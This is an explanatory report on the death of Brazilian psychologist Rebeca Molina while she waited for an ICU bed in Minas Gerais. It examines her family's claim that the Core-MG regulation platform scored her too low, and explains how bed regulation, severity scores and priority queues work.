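# The death of Rebeca Molina and the claim that an AI system in Brazil kept her from an intensive care bed

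## What happened to Rebeca Molina and what is disputed

Rebeca Cardoso Tenente Molina, a 32-year-old Brazilian psychologist, died in June 2026, hours after reaching an intensive care unit (ICU). She had waited about five days for a place there. She was in hospital in Minas Gerais, a state in southeastern Brazil. Two weeks before her admission, the state government had begun using Core-MG, a new computer platform that sorts requests for public hospital beds. Her family says that the platform scored her illness too low, that patients with higher scores went ahead of her, and that her doctors could not correct the score. The State Health Department, which runs Core-MG, replies that it registered her at once and that any transfer depends on finding a bed that fits the patient's needs. News sites in several countries soon presented the case as one of an AI system keeping a dying woman out of intensive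 care.

### Background

The dispute arose in the SUS (Sistema Único de Saúde), Brazil's public health system, which is free to users and run jointly by the federal government, the states and the municipalities. Like most public systems, it has fewer intensive care beds than it could use. An intensive care unit (ICU) treats patients whose organs are failing, with continuous monitoring, ventilators for those who cannot breathe on their own, and drugs to keep blood pressure from falling. Many small-town hospitals have no ICU, so a patient whose condition worsens there may need a bed in another city.

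Bed regulation is the SUS process that decides which waiting patient goes to which hospital bed, and when. The patient's current hospital requests a bed, and a regulation centre looks for one. When the older platform, SUSfácil, was in use, the state government's news agency, Agência Minas, reported that these centres worked round the clock. Their doctors, called regulating doctors, do not see the patient. One of them, Maria Ângela Monteiro of the Belo Horizonte centre, told the agency that their work depends directly on the team at the bedside. Core-MG replaced SUSfácil on 19 May 2026. According to *Novo sistema de regulação da saúde em Minas é alvo de críticas* (2026), on the local news site Acessa.com, the new platform organises the queue for consultations, tests, operations and hospital admissions, and prioritises cases by severity.

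Molina's death certificate lists septic shock as the cause of death. In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. In septic shock, the most severe form, blood pressure falls so low that fluids alone cannot restore it, and the organs no longer get the oxygen they need. Septic shock can kill within hours, which is why a delay of days is so important to the family's complaint. Whether getting a bed earlier would have saved her is a separate medical question.

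### From admission to death

Gizmodo's *Family Blames AI Hospital System After Woman Dies Waiting for ICU Bed* reports that Molina entered a hospital in São João Nepomuceno, a small municipality in the southeast of the state, on 2 June 2026. She had suspected gallstones, hard deposits in the gallbladder that can block the flow of bile and lead to infection. Her condition worsened quickly, and an ICU bed was requested. Gizmodo says Molina requested the transfer herself, but under bed regulation the request comes from the hospital. While she waited, her family went to court to try to force a faster transfer. The published accounts do not name the court, give a date, or say whether a judge granted an order.

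The bed that came free was in Oliveira, about 300 km away. RT en Español's *Muerte de mujer en espera de UCI desata críticas* (2026) reports that it became available on 6 June and that Molina travelled there in a private plane, two details missing from the English-language accounts. RT is a Russian state outlet, and its short article credits the Brazilian news site g1. It does not say who arranged the flight. Molina died within hours of arriving. Her family told reporters that doctors were still looking into other conditions that might have contributed, including botulism, a rare poisoning by a bacterial toxin that paralyses muscles.

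These accounts do not give the exact date of death. If the plane left on the day the bed opened, she died on 6 June or in the early hours of 7 June. The figure of five days is correct only if both 2 June and 6 June are counted, and it starts from her admission, when gallstones were suspected and the need for intensive care may not yet have been clear. If she declined after that, even quickly, her wait for an ICU bed was somewhat shorter than her stay in the first hospital. Nobody has published the day or hour of the ICU request, so it is not possible to measure the wait precisely or to check the state's statement that it acted at once.

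Nearly everything written abroad goes back to one piece of local journalism. MG1, a regional news programme on the Globo television network, interviewed the family, and g1, Globo's news site, carried the story on 11 June 2026 in its section for the Zona da Mata, the region that includes São João Nepomuceno. g1 presented it as the death of a psychologist who had waited five days for a bed and whose family contested the new regulation system. The foreign headlines led with AI. RT en Español links to the g1 report, while Gizmodo, IBTimes UK and Wilkins, in *Woman’s Death Blamed on Hospital’s AI System* on the technology site Futurism, cite MG1. Agreement among these outlets is not independent confirmation, because they all rely on the same local reporting and, for most of the important details, on one relative.

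### The family's account

That relative is Sâmela Cardoso Tenente Furtado, Molina's twin sister and a lawyer. She told MG1 that Molina's condition called for a 10 and that, in Gizmodo's translation, "the system only accepted her as a 6.8". Wilkins's article quotes Furtado at greatest length, including her statement that a patient with an 8, or even a 6.9, would jump ahead of Molina. A difference of a tenth of a point means almost nothing medically, but it is enough to lose a patient their place in a queue ordered strictly by score.

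Furtado also said that her sister's severity level did not change as new test results came in. Gizmodo takes this to mean that Core-MG failed to respond as the results got worse, which is the natural reading. But the English wording that Wilkins prints is ambiguous. In it, Furtado says that the system would not accept a higher severity level "because of the tests that were constantly feeding it data", which could also mean that the test values themselves kept the level down, whatever the doctors thought of the patient. The first reading describes a defect in how the platform updates, while the second describes a platform that may be working as its designers intended, with no room for a doctor's impression.

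Furtado's broadest charge was that "doctors lost the autonomy to decide if a patient is very seriously ..." and that this judgement had passed from the doctor in the room to "the Core". This goes well beyond a complaint about a wrong score, because an error that doctors can overwrite may do harm only until someone notices it, whereas a score that nobody can overwrite decides the case. She also objected to how the case was handled, telling MG1 that her sister was not just a number or a protocol but a woman with a family and plans.

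Furtado was close to the events and gives a specific figure, which lends her claim some weight, but it is unclear from the accounts whether she got it from a screen, a document or a conversation with hospital staff. The evidence for the 10 is weaker, because "She would have been a 10" is a conditional, and no account attributes that number to a named doctor or shows that anyone tried to enter it. The accounts also do not quote any of the doctors who treated Molina. IBTimes UK writes that doctors pushed for a transfer and that the system overrode them "time and again", but it attributes this to the relatives and adds no witness of its own.

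### The State Health Department's reply

The department told MG1 that it had registered Molina immediately, that the choice of a bed depends on distance and on which vacant beds suit the patient's clinical needs, and that Core-MG had not fundamentally changed the criteria for managing a patient's case or searching for a bed. RT en Español reports that the department also credited the platform with more speed and transparency. In these versions of its reply, the department neither mentions the 6.8 nor disputes the length of the wait.

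The department's point about registration does not answer the family's complaint. Furtado objects to Molina's rank once she was in the queue, and a patient can be entered promptly and still be ranked too low. Reports also differ on what the department said. Gizmodo quotes it as saying that Molina was "registered" at once, while RT en Español's wording is that she was "regulated" (*regulada*) at once. "Registered" would mean only that her request was in the system, while "regulated" suggests that the regulation centre had already begun to deal with it.

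The remark about suitable beds matters more, because it offers a rival explanation of the delay. If no suitable bed came free within reach until 6 June, Molina would have waited just as long with a score of 10. If suitable beds did come free and went to patients with scores of 6.9 and 8, her score lengthened her wait, and so did the error if the score was too low. A list of the ICU beds that the state assigned between 2 and 6 June, with the scores of the patients who got them, would largely settle which of these happened. No such list appears in any account of the case.

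The department's claim that the criteria are much as before is hard to reconcile with the state's own publicity. Before the launch, Agência Minas quoted the state's health secretary, Fábio Baccheretti, promising a new regulation model with standardised protocols, and said the platform would use AI to speed up the filtering and cross-checking of data. After the launch, the agency described mandatory data fields and indicators of clinical priority that help to classify patients by severity. On 19 June, eight days after the g1 report, Agência Minas' *Minas reduz espera por leitos e agiliza internações com nova plataforma* marked the platform's first month without mentioning Molina, and explained that each large health region had previously regulated beds in its own way and that the process was now more uniform. The department's claim and the publicity could both be true, since the medical grounds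 for preferring one patient to another may have stayed the same while the tool that collects and sorts the information changed. But the family blames the tool, so the department's claim does not answer their objection.

The state responded more directly to the charge about doctors, though in general terms and not about Molina. It said that the platform makes only a first classification and that regulating doctors then reassess every request. Furtado was speaking of the doctors at the bedside. A regulating doctor could have reviewed the case, and the treating doctors could still have felt they had no say in the result.

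### Errors in the coverage

Several mistakes spread with the story, and some misrepresent the family's complaint. The most serious is the claim that Molina never got an ICU bed. IBTimes UK opens with a woman who "allegedly died without receiving an ICU bed", and the Ukrainian technology site hi-tech.ua put the same idea in its headline, *AI prevented admission to intensive care*. Molina did reach an ICU and died there. The family's complaint is about the delay, and showing that the delay killed her would require comparing what treatment did for her on arrival with what the same treatment might have done days earlier.

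Gizmodo writes that the system "downgraded" her condition, which suggests that her score started high and then fell. But Furtado describes a score that was too low and would not rise.

Others are slips about geography and ownership. Wilkins places the free bed in "the state of Oliveira", but Oliveira is a city in Minas Gerais, so Molina never left the state. The headline on the same article blames a "hospital's AI system", and IBTimes UK refers to a hospital algorithm, but Core-MG belongs to the State Health Department, and the hospital in São João Nepomuceno was just one of its users. Hi-tech.ua says the relatives filed lawsuits against "law enforcement agencies", probably a mistranslation of the news that they had gone to court.

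The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, keeps a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on the case, *Brazilian Woman Dies After AI System Delays ICU Transfer*, states as fact that the system overruled doctors' assessments and contributed to the death. The press articles it is based on attribute the same statements to the family, and the entry adds no further evidence about what Core-MG did. The OECD labels the text as AI-generated and warns readers not to take it as the organisation's official view.

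Reports differ on whether the family has filed a suit over the death. IBTimes UK writes that it has, the OECD entry describes the family as "pursuing legal action", and Gizmodo and Wilkins mention only the earlier attempt to speed up the transfer.

The family's case is easy to confuse with a suit over Core-MG from the same weeks. On 9 June the city of Juiz de Fora, the main centre for specialised hospital care in that part of the state, sued the state government over the change of platform. According to *Sistema SUSFácil gera embate entre Prefeitura de Juiz de Fora e Estado* (Acessa.com, 2026), Marcus Motta, the city's attorney general, complained that the state was now sending patients to more distant cities, where their families could not easily follow them. The city's suit is about the regulation of beds across the region, and the article does not mention Molina, although a bed 300 km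 away fits Motta's description. *PJF move ação civil pública contra nova central estadual de regulação* (Zanella, 2026) reports a second death in the region, that of a mother of twins from the town of Mar de Espanha who died during a search for a neurological ICU bed through the SUS.

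## How a patient in Minas Gerais gets a public ICU bed

A request for an ICU bed in Minas Gerais starts with the doctor at the bedside, goes to a regulation centre, and ends with a hospital that can accept or refuse the patient. Any of the three can delay admission, as can the journey to the hospital, so a long wait does not by itself show that the software was at fault.

SUSfácil carried these requests from 2006 until May 2026, and there is far more public information about how it worked than about Core-MG. CIB-SUS/MG, the commission in which the state and its municipalities agree on health policy, approved the state's rules for urgent admissions in September 2022 (CIB-SUS/MG, 2022). Most of the duties in those rules apply to SUSfácil or any system that replaces it, so they should also have applied to Molina's case unless the state has since changed them. The practical steps come from *Tutorial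 para utilização do SUSfácilMG pelas Centrais de Regulação*, the State Health Department's (SES-MG) 2023 manual for the centres' staff.

More than 1.1 million patients went through SUSfácil in 2024, according to Agência Minas' October 2025 article *Minas aprimora regulação para agilizar transferências e busca de leitos no SUS*. Thirteen regional centres handled them. Two of the state's large health regions shared a centre in Teófilo Otoni, and the others each had their own.

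### The hospital's request

The treating doctor at the requesting hospital fills in an electronic report (*laudo*), on which every later step depends. It describes the patient's condition, test results, complications and the care they need. In SUSfácil, the requesting hospital also stated how severe the case was.

The rules require the treating doctor to update the report at least every 12 hours and whenever the patient's condition changes, so a request that stayed open for four days should contain about eight updates. In Molina's case, those entries would show what the hospital reported as she got worse, and when. They would also help to test Furtado's statement that the severity level did not change as new results came in. If the hospital entered the results promptly and the level still did not change, the explanation would lie with the platform or the people reviewing the request. If the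 hospital entered them late, the centre was working from outdated information that described a patient with suspected gallstones.

The same doctor has to stabilise the patient until the transfer, answer the centre's questions by chat, and be available to discuss the case. In a small hospital, dealing with the centre takes time away from caring for a patient who is deteriorating. SUSfácil automatically cancelled a request after 72 hours if the hospital had recorded no clinical update or had not answered the centre's questions. The state has not said whether Core-MG does the same, and no account suggests that Molina's request was cancelled this way.

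The rules also forbid doctors to enter slanted or untrue information. A doctor who exaggerates may get one patient a bed sooner but make another wait longer.

### Sorting and review

Once the report was complete, SUSfácil sent it to the regional centre and placed it in a group on the regulating doctor's screen. The group depended on the severity level the hospital had entered, whether the patient needed an ICU bed, certain diagnoses, and whether the requesting hospital could admit the patient itself. According to the manual, this helped staff spot time-critical cases. So automatic sorting is not new in Minas Gerais, but SUSfácil sorted partly on a judgement made at the bedside, and the manual describes groups of similar cases rather than a numerical ranking of patients.

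The regulating doctor then read the report and decided what kind of bed the patient needed and how urgently. The rules give this doctor the decision on severity and priority, and SUSfácil had a function for changing the level the hospital had entered. If the doctor needed more information, they recorded a query, which sent the report back to the hospital. The centre then waited for an answer or contacted the hospital directly, and the delay depended on how quickly the hospital replied. The doctor could also refuse a request as unjustified or reclassify it as non-urgent, which sent it to the health department of the patient's home town.

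CIB-SUS/MG's rules require the centres to analyse each request and start work on it immediately, and to continue without interruption until the patient has a suitable place. The State Health Department said it registered Molina at once, which is the minimum the rules require. That statement does not show what the centre did over the following days.

### Finding and securing a bed

Once the centre had a usable report, its operators searched for a bed under the regulating doctor's supervision. They had to consider whether a hospital had the equipment and specialists for the case, whether it had a vacancy, and whether it was the agreed destination for patients from that municipality. In an emergency, the agreed destination was only a guide. SUSfácil's search screen had filters for free beds and agreed destinations, and operators could switch both off to see more options. They could also create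 an extra bed on the screen for a full hospital.

The search began in the patient's own health region. If the regulating doctor certified that the region had no suitable bed, the request could go to a centre elsewhere in the state. The bed found for Molina was in Oliveira, 300 km away, which suggests that her request went through this wider search. It is not known how long the centre first spent looking closer to her home.

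The centre then sent an online reservation request to the hospital it had chosen. A doctor there could confirm it, ask for more information through the centre, or refuse. The rules allow a refusal only when the hospital lacks the necessary resources, and the doctor has to give reasons. If the centre accepted the refusal, it tried other hospitals until one agreed. A patient who was first in line could still wait through several refusals.

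If the system's map showed free beds at a suitable hospital but the hospital failed to answer in time, the regulating doctor could send the patient there without confirmation. The centre could also use the *vaga zero*, or "zero vacancy", to send a patient to the best available emergency service even when it had no free bed. According to an earlier SES-MG tutorial, the receiving hospital did not need to confirm such a transfer. A *vaga zero* gets the patient to a better-equipped hospital, but the patient may still have to wait there for an ICU bed.

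If the SUS had no bed, the coordinator of the regional centre could buy one in a private hospital, or the regulating doctor on duty could do so when the coordinator was away. The rules allow this when a patient is at imminent risk of death or serious harm, or when a court has ordered it. The hospital must already have registered the request, and the centre must first have searched the public network. If no private bed was for sale, the state could requisition one in exceptional cases.

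These powers gave the centre other options when a patient was close to death and no public bed was free. The State Health Department's explanation, that a transfer depends on finding a suitable vacancy, is true of an ordinary transfer but leaves out these options. The department has not said whether the centre tried any of them for Molina, though the centre may have. A private hospital can also be full, and moving an unstable patient to an emergency room with no ICU bed is risky.

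### Transport

Once a hospital had accepted the patient, the treating doctor reassessed them to decide what kind of transport they needed. The regulating doctor chose among the available vehicles and arranged a mobile ICU, by road or air, if the patient needed one. Staff at the centre followed the transfer until the patient arrived. The requesting hospital recorded the departure, and the receiving hospital recorded the arrival.

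A free bed is of little use until a suitable ambulance or aircraft is ready, and the patient may be too unstable to move when it arrives. Distance makes both problems worse. The state has its own air ambulance service and has spent R$269 million on aircraft, according to Agência Minas' *Governo de Minas destaca avanços e recorde de investimentos na saúde pública*, so it is unclear why Molina reportedly flew in a private plane. The state may have hired the plane, or the family may have found it because no public aircraft was available. In the second case, transport would have added a delay unrelated to her score.

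### What changed on 19 May 2026

The state switched every region to Core-MG at once. The State Health Council had proposed starting in regions with lower demand, according to *Novo sistema de regulação da saúde em Minas é alvo de críticas*, but the department did not do so. Molina entered hospital two weeks after the switch, so her request began on the new platform. Juiz de Fora alleges in *Sistema SUSFácil gera embate entre Prefeitura de Juiz de Fora e Estado* that data was poorly transferred from SUSfácil. This could have disrupted the queue she was in, but it should not have damaged her own record.

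The main change for the requesting hospital was the form. Core-MG has mandatory fields and built-in care protocols, which are standard instructions on what information to give for a particular kind of case. The department described them on 2 June, the day Molina was admitted, in Agência Minas' article *Governo de Minas avança na modernização digital da regulação de leitos*. Poliana Cardoso Lopes, the deputy health secretary, said in the article that hospital teams had to fill in the fields well for patients to go where their condition required. Hospitals can also attach test results. Isabella Brasil Teixeira, who manages the internal bed team at a hospital in Juiz de Fora, told Agência Minas that this made it easier for her hospital's doctors to assess a patient before accepting a transfer.

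Mandatory fields should reduce back-and-forth queries. They also make the outcome depend more on the form, because Core-MG uses the entries to set its priority indicators and first classification. The department has not said whether the treating doctor still enters a severity level, as the requesting hospital did in SUSfácil. If that field is gone, treating doctors no longer have a direct say in how their patients are first ranked, and Furtado's complaint about lost autonomy has a concrete basis even if a regulating doctor looks at every request.

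Hospitals now update the bed map three times a day. The 2022 rules required them to keep it in line with the beds they actually had, but set no timetable. Updates three times a day are about eight hours apart on average, long enough for an ICU bed to open and fill again. The department also says the platform runs an "active search" for beds, continuously monitoring hospital capacity and cross-checking data to find vacancies and contingency beds. It is unclear how the platform can do this continuously when the map changes three times a day, unless it also uses other data.

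Core-MG also records how long a request waits for regulation, how long the receiving hospital spends considering it, and when the centre chooses a destination. If the platform works as the department describes, it recorded these times for Molina's request. They would show whether the request spent most of its time at the centre or with hospitals deciding whether to take her.

The state also planned to make the rules more uniform across the health regions and to run regulation from Belo Horizonte, with its regional health offices as local contacts. In January 2026 it was recruiting regulating doctors for an operations centre in the capital, the Central de Operações para Regulação Estadual, or Core, a name later used for the platform too. According to Agência Minas' *Saúde prorroga inscrições para médicos reguladores em Minas Gerais*, it had three posts to fill immediately and planned a reserve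 list. The state has not made clear how much of the work the 13 regional centres kept. It says that it still tries to place patients near home, but municipal officials around the city of Passos told the newspaper Folha da Manhã that the new system was sending patients to distant cities when suitable care was available closer by.

### Where Core-MG came from

The State Health Department began reviewing its bed regulation in 2022. Baccheretti, the health secretary, said in October 2025 that officials had looked at systems in other states before choosing a platform they called Regulação 4.0. They worked with LAIS, a health technology laboratory at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Norte (UFRN), in northeastern Brazil. LAIS had developed bed-regulation systems during the Covid-19 pandemic, according to the *Relatório Final Projeto FiscalizaRN*, a report in the laboratory's own archive.

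The most detailed description of the plan is FUNPEC's *Requisitos técnicos para cotação e contratação* (July 2025), a specification for prospective contractors. FUNPEC, the foundation handling the contract, wrote that it had no in-house team for this kind of development and needed a technology start-up to help build tools for appointments, tests, dialysis, cancer treatment, surgery and emergencies. The emergency module was to cover triage, prioritisation, vacancies, transfers and auditing. The specification also covered clinical protocols and the automation of regulation. FUNPEC wanted audit trails and records that nobody could alter. If Core-MG has these features, the state should be able to reconstruct Molina's place in the queue at any hour, along with any change to her score and who made it.

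FUNPEC allowed 24 months for development, followed by at least a year of support. In October 2025 the project was still at the requirements-gathering stage, and Core-MG went live seven months later. SES-MG's *Programação Conexão Minas-Saúde* (2026) shows that the department put Core on the programme of a public event on 7 April 2026 as a "new model and new tool". That month LAIS was still recruiting researchers for the Minas Gerais project through LAIS/UFRN's *Edital nº 003/2026* (2026). Airton Carlos da Silva, a regulating doctor in Belo Horizonte and a former SUSfácil coordinator, told a state legislative hearing on 1 July that the launch had been rushed and that regulating doctors had taken no part in designing the tool.

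Core-MG is probably Regulação 4.0 under another name, or at least the first part of it. Both were projects of the same department to replace SUSfácil, with standard protocols, more regulating doctors and a central operation in Belo Horizonte. But the link is an inference, because the state's two main articles on the launched platform mention neither Regulação 4.0 nor LAIS. Given the 24-month schedule, the platform that went live in May may also have lacked functions that the state had announced for the finished product. The state's promises about Regulação 4.0 therefore may not all describe the software that handled Molina's request.

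The cost is also poorly documented. Acessa.com reports an estimate of R$23 million for setting up Core-MG, in a passage about a health workers' union that wanted the state's audit court to examine the spending. The article does not say who made the estimate or whether it includes the university's work.

The name "Core" can be confusing. Minas Gerais has expanded it in at least two ways, as the operations centre above and as Central Estadual de Regulação de Ofertas, and Acessa.com uses a third version. Mato Grosso do Sul, a neighbouring state, has an unrelated CORE, the Complexo Regulador Estadual. HU-UFGD, a university hospital there, has instructions for admitting patients through it, but they don't apply to bed assignment in Minas Gerais.

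### What the state has called AI

Before the launch, state officials spoke freely about AI. In October 2025, Baccheretti promised AI that would filter and cross-check data faster to find a bed with the resources a patient needed. At the time, he did not mention using it to judge how ill patients were.

Baccheretti went further on 16 March 2026, two months before the launch. Agência Minas' *Saúde de Minas aposta em inteligência artificial para acelerar decisões* reports that the technology would help staff triage patients and move them between hospitals. "Artificial intelligence does not replace the doctor," Baccheretti told journalists. He said it organised information and helped identify serious cases sooner. This is close to what the family complains about, because a priority score is meant to identify serious cases.

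The articles of 2 and 19 June, published after the launch, describe automated cross-checking, priority indicators and "modern technologies" but do not mention AI. The cross-checking closely resembles what Baccheretti had called AI in October, so the bed search is the function that best fits the state's own use of the term. The case for calling the priority indicators AI rests on his broader remarks in March. FUNPEC's specification also leaves open whether these functions use AI. It includes triage and prioritisation without mentioning AI, and uses the term only for data analysis in support of scientific research.

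Molina's score of 6.8 could have come from a machine-learning model, which works out its own rules from past cases, or from a fixed table that awards points for blood pressure, oxygen levels and diagnosis. Nothing the state has published shows which of the two Core-MG uses. Officials had used the term "AI" mainly for the search for beds, but the headlines about an AI that kept a woman out of intensive care applied it to the ranking of patients.

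## How a priority score orders the waiting list

The State Health Department has not published the formula behind Core-MG's priority score, and no public manual, protocol or resolution gives its scale, inputs or weights. The fullest official description, which Agência Minas published on 19 June, is two sentences long and does not explain how the platform produces its priority indicators. According to Agência Minas, the department offers manuals to the hospitals and managers who use the platform. If those manuals explain the score, the hospital in São João Nepomuceno could have looked up how Core-MG produced Molina's.

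### What a score of 6.8 can show

The score of 6.8 comes from Molina's family. If it is right, and if a patient with 6.9 would have gone ahead of her, then Core-MG scores patients to at least one decimal place and puts those with the highest scores first. The top of the scale is probably 10.

A priority score compares patients scored by the same rule at the same time. Molina's 6.8 does not show how many people were ahead of her, because the same score could put a patient first in line on a quiet day and twentieth on a busy one. Unless the designers built the score as a probability, 6.8 does not mean a 68% chance of dying. Nor does it necessarily mean that she was about two-thirds as ill as a patient with a 10.

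To show that 6.8 was too low, someone would need either the formula and Molina's test results, to check the arithmetic, or a doctor's comparison of her condition with the other patients' on the list. Furtado's statement that her sister should have been a 10 includes no such comparison.

Whether the number came from a points table or a machine-learning model is unknown, but the state was interested in both before Core-MG existed. In 2024 SES-MG published *Conheças os desafios de inovação do SUS-MG*, a list of problems for innovators to solve, which included how to automate bed regulation in SUSfácil with machine learning and with prioritisation protocols. The specification that FUNPEC issued a year later requires detailed "business rules" but not a model that predicts which patients will die. This leaning towards fixed rules makes a points table somewhat more likely, though the contractors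 may have built something else.

### Adding up points

The best-known points table in intensive care is SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which Jean-Louis Vincent and colleagues published in 1996. It scores each of six organ systems from 0 (normal) to 4 (severe failure), for a total of 0 to 24 points. A 2025 revision, SOFA-2, kept the six systems and changed some thresholds. The table below applies the original thresholds to an invented patient with sepsis, on arrival and twelve hours later.

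| Organ system | Measure | On arrival | Points | 12 hours later | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | Oxygen pressure in arterial blood, divided by the fraction of oxygen breathed in | 280 | 2 | 180, on a ventilator | 3 |
| Clotting | Platelets, thousands per microlitre | 90 | 2 | 80 | 2 |
| Liver | Bilirubin, mg/dL | 3.0 | 2 | 3.4 | 2 |
| Circulation | Mean blood pressure, or the drugs needed to maintain it | 65 mmHg, no drugs | 1 | Noradrenaline, 0.15 µg/kg/min | 4 |
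| Brain | Glasgow Coma Scale (15 is fully alert) | 14 | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| Kidneys | Creatinine, mg/dL | 2.2 | 2 | 3.6 | 3 |
| **Total** | | | **10** | | **16** |

Anyone with the results can repeat this sum and see which organ changed the total. Half of the rise from 10 to 16 comes from the circulation score, because the patient went from having slightly low blood pressure to needing a high dose of a drug to maintain it.

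Molina's reported score cannot be a SOFA total, because SOFA totals are always whole numbers. It also cannot be a SOFA total converted to a ten-point scale, because 16 points out of 24 converts to 6.7 and 17 points to 7.1, with no possible score in between. Core-MG may still use SOFA as one of several inputs.

SOFA describes how badly a patient's organs are failing, and its designers did not intend it for rationing beds. A very high total can mean that a patient needs intensive care urgently, or that they are unlikely to survive even with it. Brazil's Federal Council of Medicine (CFM) describes a "prioritisation model" that takes account of both the patient's needs and how likely admission is to help. The council adds that nobody has fully validated any of the approaches to ICU admission it reviews, and that vital signs are too unreliable to use on their own.

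During the Covid-19 pandemic, Brazilian doctors tried to combine need and likely benefit in one number, the *Escore Unificado de Priorização* (EUP), or unified priority score. It covers organ failure, other illnesses and general frailty. *Inteligência artificial aplicada ao ecossistema de regulação* (Barreto, 2024) credits the score to the regional medical council of Pernambuco, a state in the northeast. Nearby Rio Grande do Norte recorded it in RegulaRN, the bed-regulation platform it built with the laboratory LAIS. *Os impactos do Escore Unificado de Priorização (EUP) na regulação do acesso* (Veras, 2024), a doctoral thesis, examines the score's effects there. LAIS therefore had experience of a points score in a working bed queue before it worked with Minas Gerais on that state's project.

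Points tables can also include factors other than the patient's condition. USP's *Classificação de gravidade COVID 19 sem pontuação* (2021), a one-page sheet on a University of São Paulo website, classifies Covid-19 patients by age, body mass index, the kind of oxygen support they need and their test results. It also counts the time a request has spent in regulation, in five bands from under 6 hours to over 48. Staff count any missing item as one point. Both rules can change a patient's place in the queue, and no public source shows whether Core-MG has similar ones.

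### Learning from past cases

Developers build a machine-learning model from the records of earlier patients whose outcomes are known. A program searches for the combination of inputs that best separates, for example, patients who died from those who went home, then applies it to a new patient. The designers can convert the resulting probability into a score out of ten. No person chooses the weights, and with some kinds of model it is hard to explain why one patient scored higher than another.

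Tiago Barreto's doctoral thesis, completed at UFRN in September 2024, is the published example closest to the Minas Gerais project. Barreto worked with LAIS and used 72,422 bed-regulation records from RegulaRN. Of these, 25,366 were for Covid-19 beds and dated from April 2020 to August 2022. The other 47,056 came from the platform's general-bed version and dated from October 2021 to January 2024.

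The models were meant to predict whether a patient would be discharged or die. Barreto removed incomplete records and those with another outcome, such as a transfer. That left 18,865 Covid-19 cases, 38,023 general cases in adults and children, and 1,637 in newborns. The inputs for the general cases included age, sex, diagnosis, type of bed and two points scores, SOFA and the EUP. A platform could likewise use points scores as inputs to a predictive model.

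Several standard techniques were tested in the same way, including decision trees, groups of trees that correct one another's errors, and small neural networks. On the Covid-19 data, the most accurate model, a neural network, was right in 84.0% of cases. The best area under the curve was 91.6%, which means that model would give a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived about 92 times in 100. For the general beds, the best accuracy was 87.8% in adults and children and 87.5% in newborns.

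These results are limited evidence of how well the model would rank a queue. Accuracy depends on how common death is. If 80% of patients went home, a program that predicted discharge for everybody would be right 80% of the time. The more serious problem is that the inputs included the length of the hospital stay and the type of bed the patient occupied at the end. A regulating doctor knows neither when a request arrives. Patients whose last bed was in an ICU are more likely to have died, so this information makes prediction easier than it would be in practice. A test of how well such a model ranks waiting patients would have to train and evaluate it using only what the hospital knew at the time of the request.

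The records also follow patients who got a bed, so they lack outcomes for people who died waiting, although preventing such deaths is a main purpose of a priority score. A patient's predicted risk of death is also not a measure of priority. One patient may be very likely to die with or without intensive care, while another with a lower risk may survive only if a bed comes in time. More powerful AI than Barreto used would not remove these problems, because they come from the choice of data and of the outcome to predict.

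Barreto presented the models as an aid to regulating doctors, who would keep the final say, and tested them on past records, not in a live queue. A year after the thesis, the state was working with the same laboratory on Regulação 4.0. A later recruitment notice strengthens the link between that project and Core-MG, because Agência Minas described the new posts as preparation for both "Core" and the Regulação 4.0 platform. But no public document shows that Barreto's models, or any successor to them, were used in the software that handled Molina's request.

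Either kind of score needs testing before it determines anyone's place in a queue. The designers could run it on old requests, using only the information available at the time, and see whether the patients it ranked low later deteriorated. *Novo sistema de regulação da saúde em Minas é alvo de críticas* reports that Bella Gonçalves, the state legislator who called the July hearing on Core-MG, complained there that the state had shown no tests proving the system safe. FUNPEC's specification required continuous testing, but a platform could pass on every aspect it lists (code quality, performance, stability, security, availability and fit with the regulation process) and still put patients in the wrong order.

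### How a small difference can cost days

In a queue ordered strictly by score, a patient waits for everyone already ahead and for everyone who arrives later with a higher score. The later arrivals can add more to the wait than those already ahead. The following example uses invented numbers and does not estimate anything about Core-MG.

Suppose that three suitable ICU beds become free per day, at random times, and that patients with higher scores than ours arrive at an average rate of 2.8 per day. Nobody is ahead of our patient at the start. The next bed takes a third of a day to appear, on average. In that time an average of 2.8/3, or 0.93, higher-ranked patients arrive. Each of them adds, on average, another delay as long as our patient's own expected wait, because still more high-scoring patients can turn up while the centre is placing them. If W is the average wait in days, then

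W = 1/3 + (2.8/3) × W, which gives W = 1/(3 − 2.8) = 5 days.

Suppose the same patient has a higher score, so that only 0.1 patients per day outrank them. With the same number of hospital beds, their average wait falls to 1/(3 − 0.1) = 0.34 days, or about 8 hours.

| Higher-scoring arrivals per day | Average wait with three suitable beds per day |
|---|---|
| 2.8 | 5 days |
| 2.5 | 2 days |
| 2.0 | 1 day |
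| 1.0 | 12 hours |
| 0.1 | about 8 hours |

Most of the harm from scoring errors happens near the top of the table, where the number of higher-scoring patients almost equals the number of beds. The size of an error in points is therefore a poor guide to its effect. Raising a score from 6.8 to 6.9 changes nothing if no other patient's score falls between the two, but it could shorten the wait by a day or more if many do.

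Waits also vary widely around the average. In this example, 52% of the time a bed comes free before any higher-ranked patient arrives, and those patients leave the list after about 4 hours on average. Others wait for weeks because a run of high-scoring arrivals can keep them back. Two patients with the same score could have very different waits, so one long wait is weak evidence that a score was wrong.

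The State Health Department's explanation was a lack of suitable beds, which can delay even the patient with the highest score. If a suitable bed becomes free only once every four days, that patient waits four days on average.

The two causes also make each other worse. With 2.8 higher-scoring arrivals per day, a drop from 3 suitable beds to 2.9 doubles the average wait from 5 days to 10. Errors in the platform's hospital information could lengthen waits in this way if they hide suitable beds. Josely Ramos Pontes, a public prosecutor for health, said at the July hearing that Core-MG held inconsistent information about which hospitals were qualified for which procedures, according to *Novo sistema de regulação da saúde em Minas é alvo de críticas*. Pontes was concerned that patients might go to hospitals unable to treat them, but the same kind of error could also make the search miss a hospital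 that could treat them.

Credit for time waited limits how long newcomers can overtake a patient. Suppose every patient gains one point per day in the queue, and ours starts with 6.8 on a scale where new patients can score at most 10. After one day our patient has 7.8, and a newcomer with 7.5 no longer goes ahead. After 3.2 days our patient has 10, and no newcomer can overtake. If the higher scores are spread evenly between 6.8 and 10, the rate of overtaking falls steadily from 2.8 per day to zero over those 3.2 days, so on average at most about 4.5 newcomers go ahead. Including our patient's own bed, at most about 5.5 beds then need to become free on average. With three becoming free each day, the average wait is under two days, compared with five without this credit.

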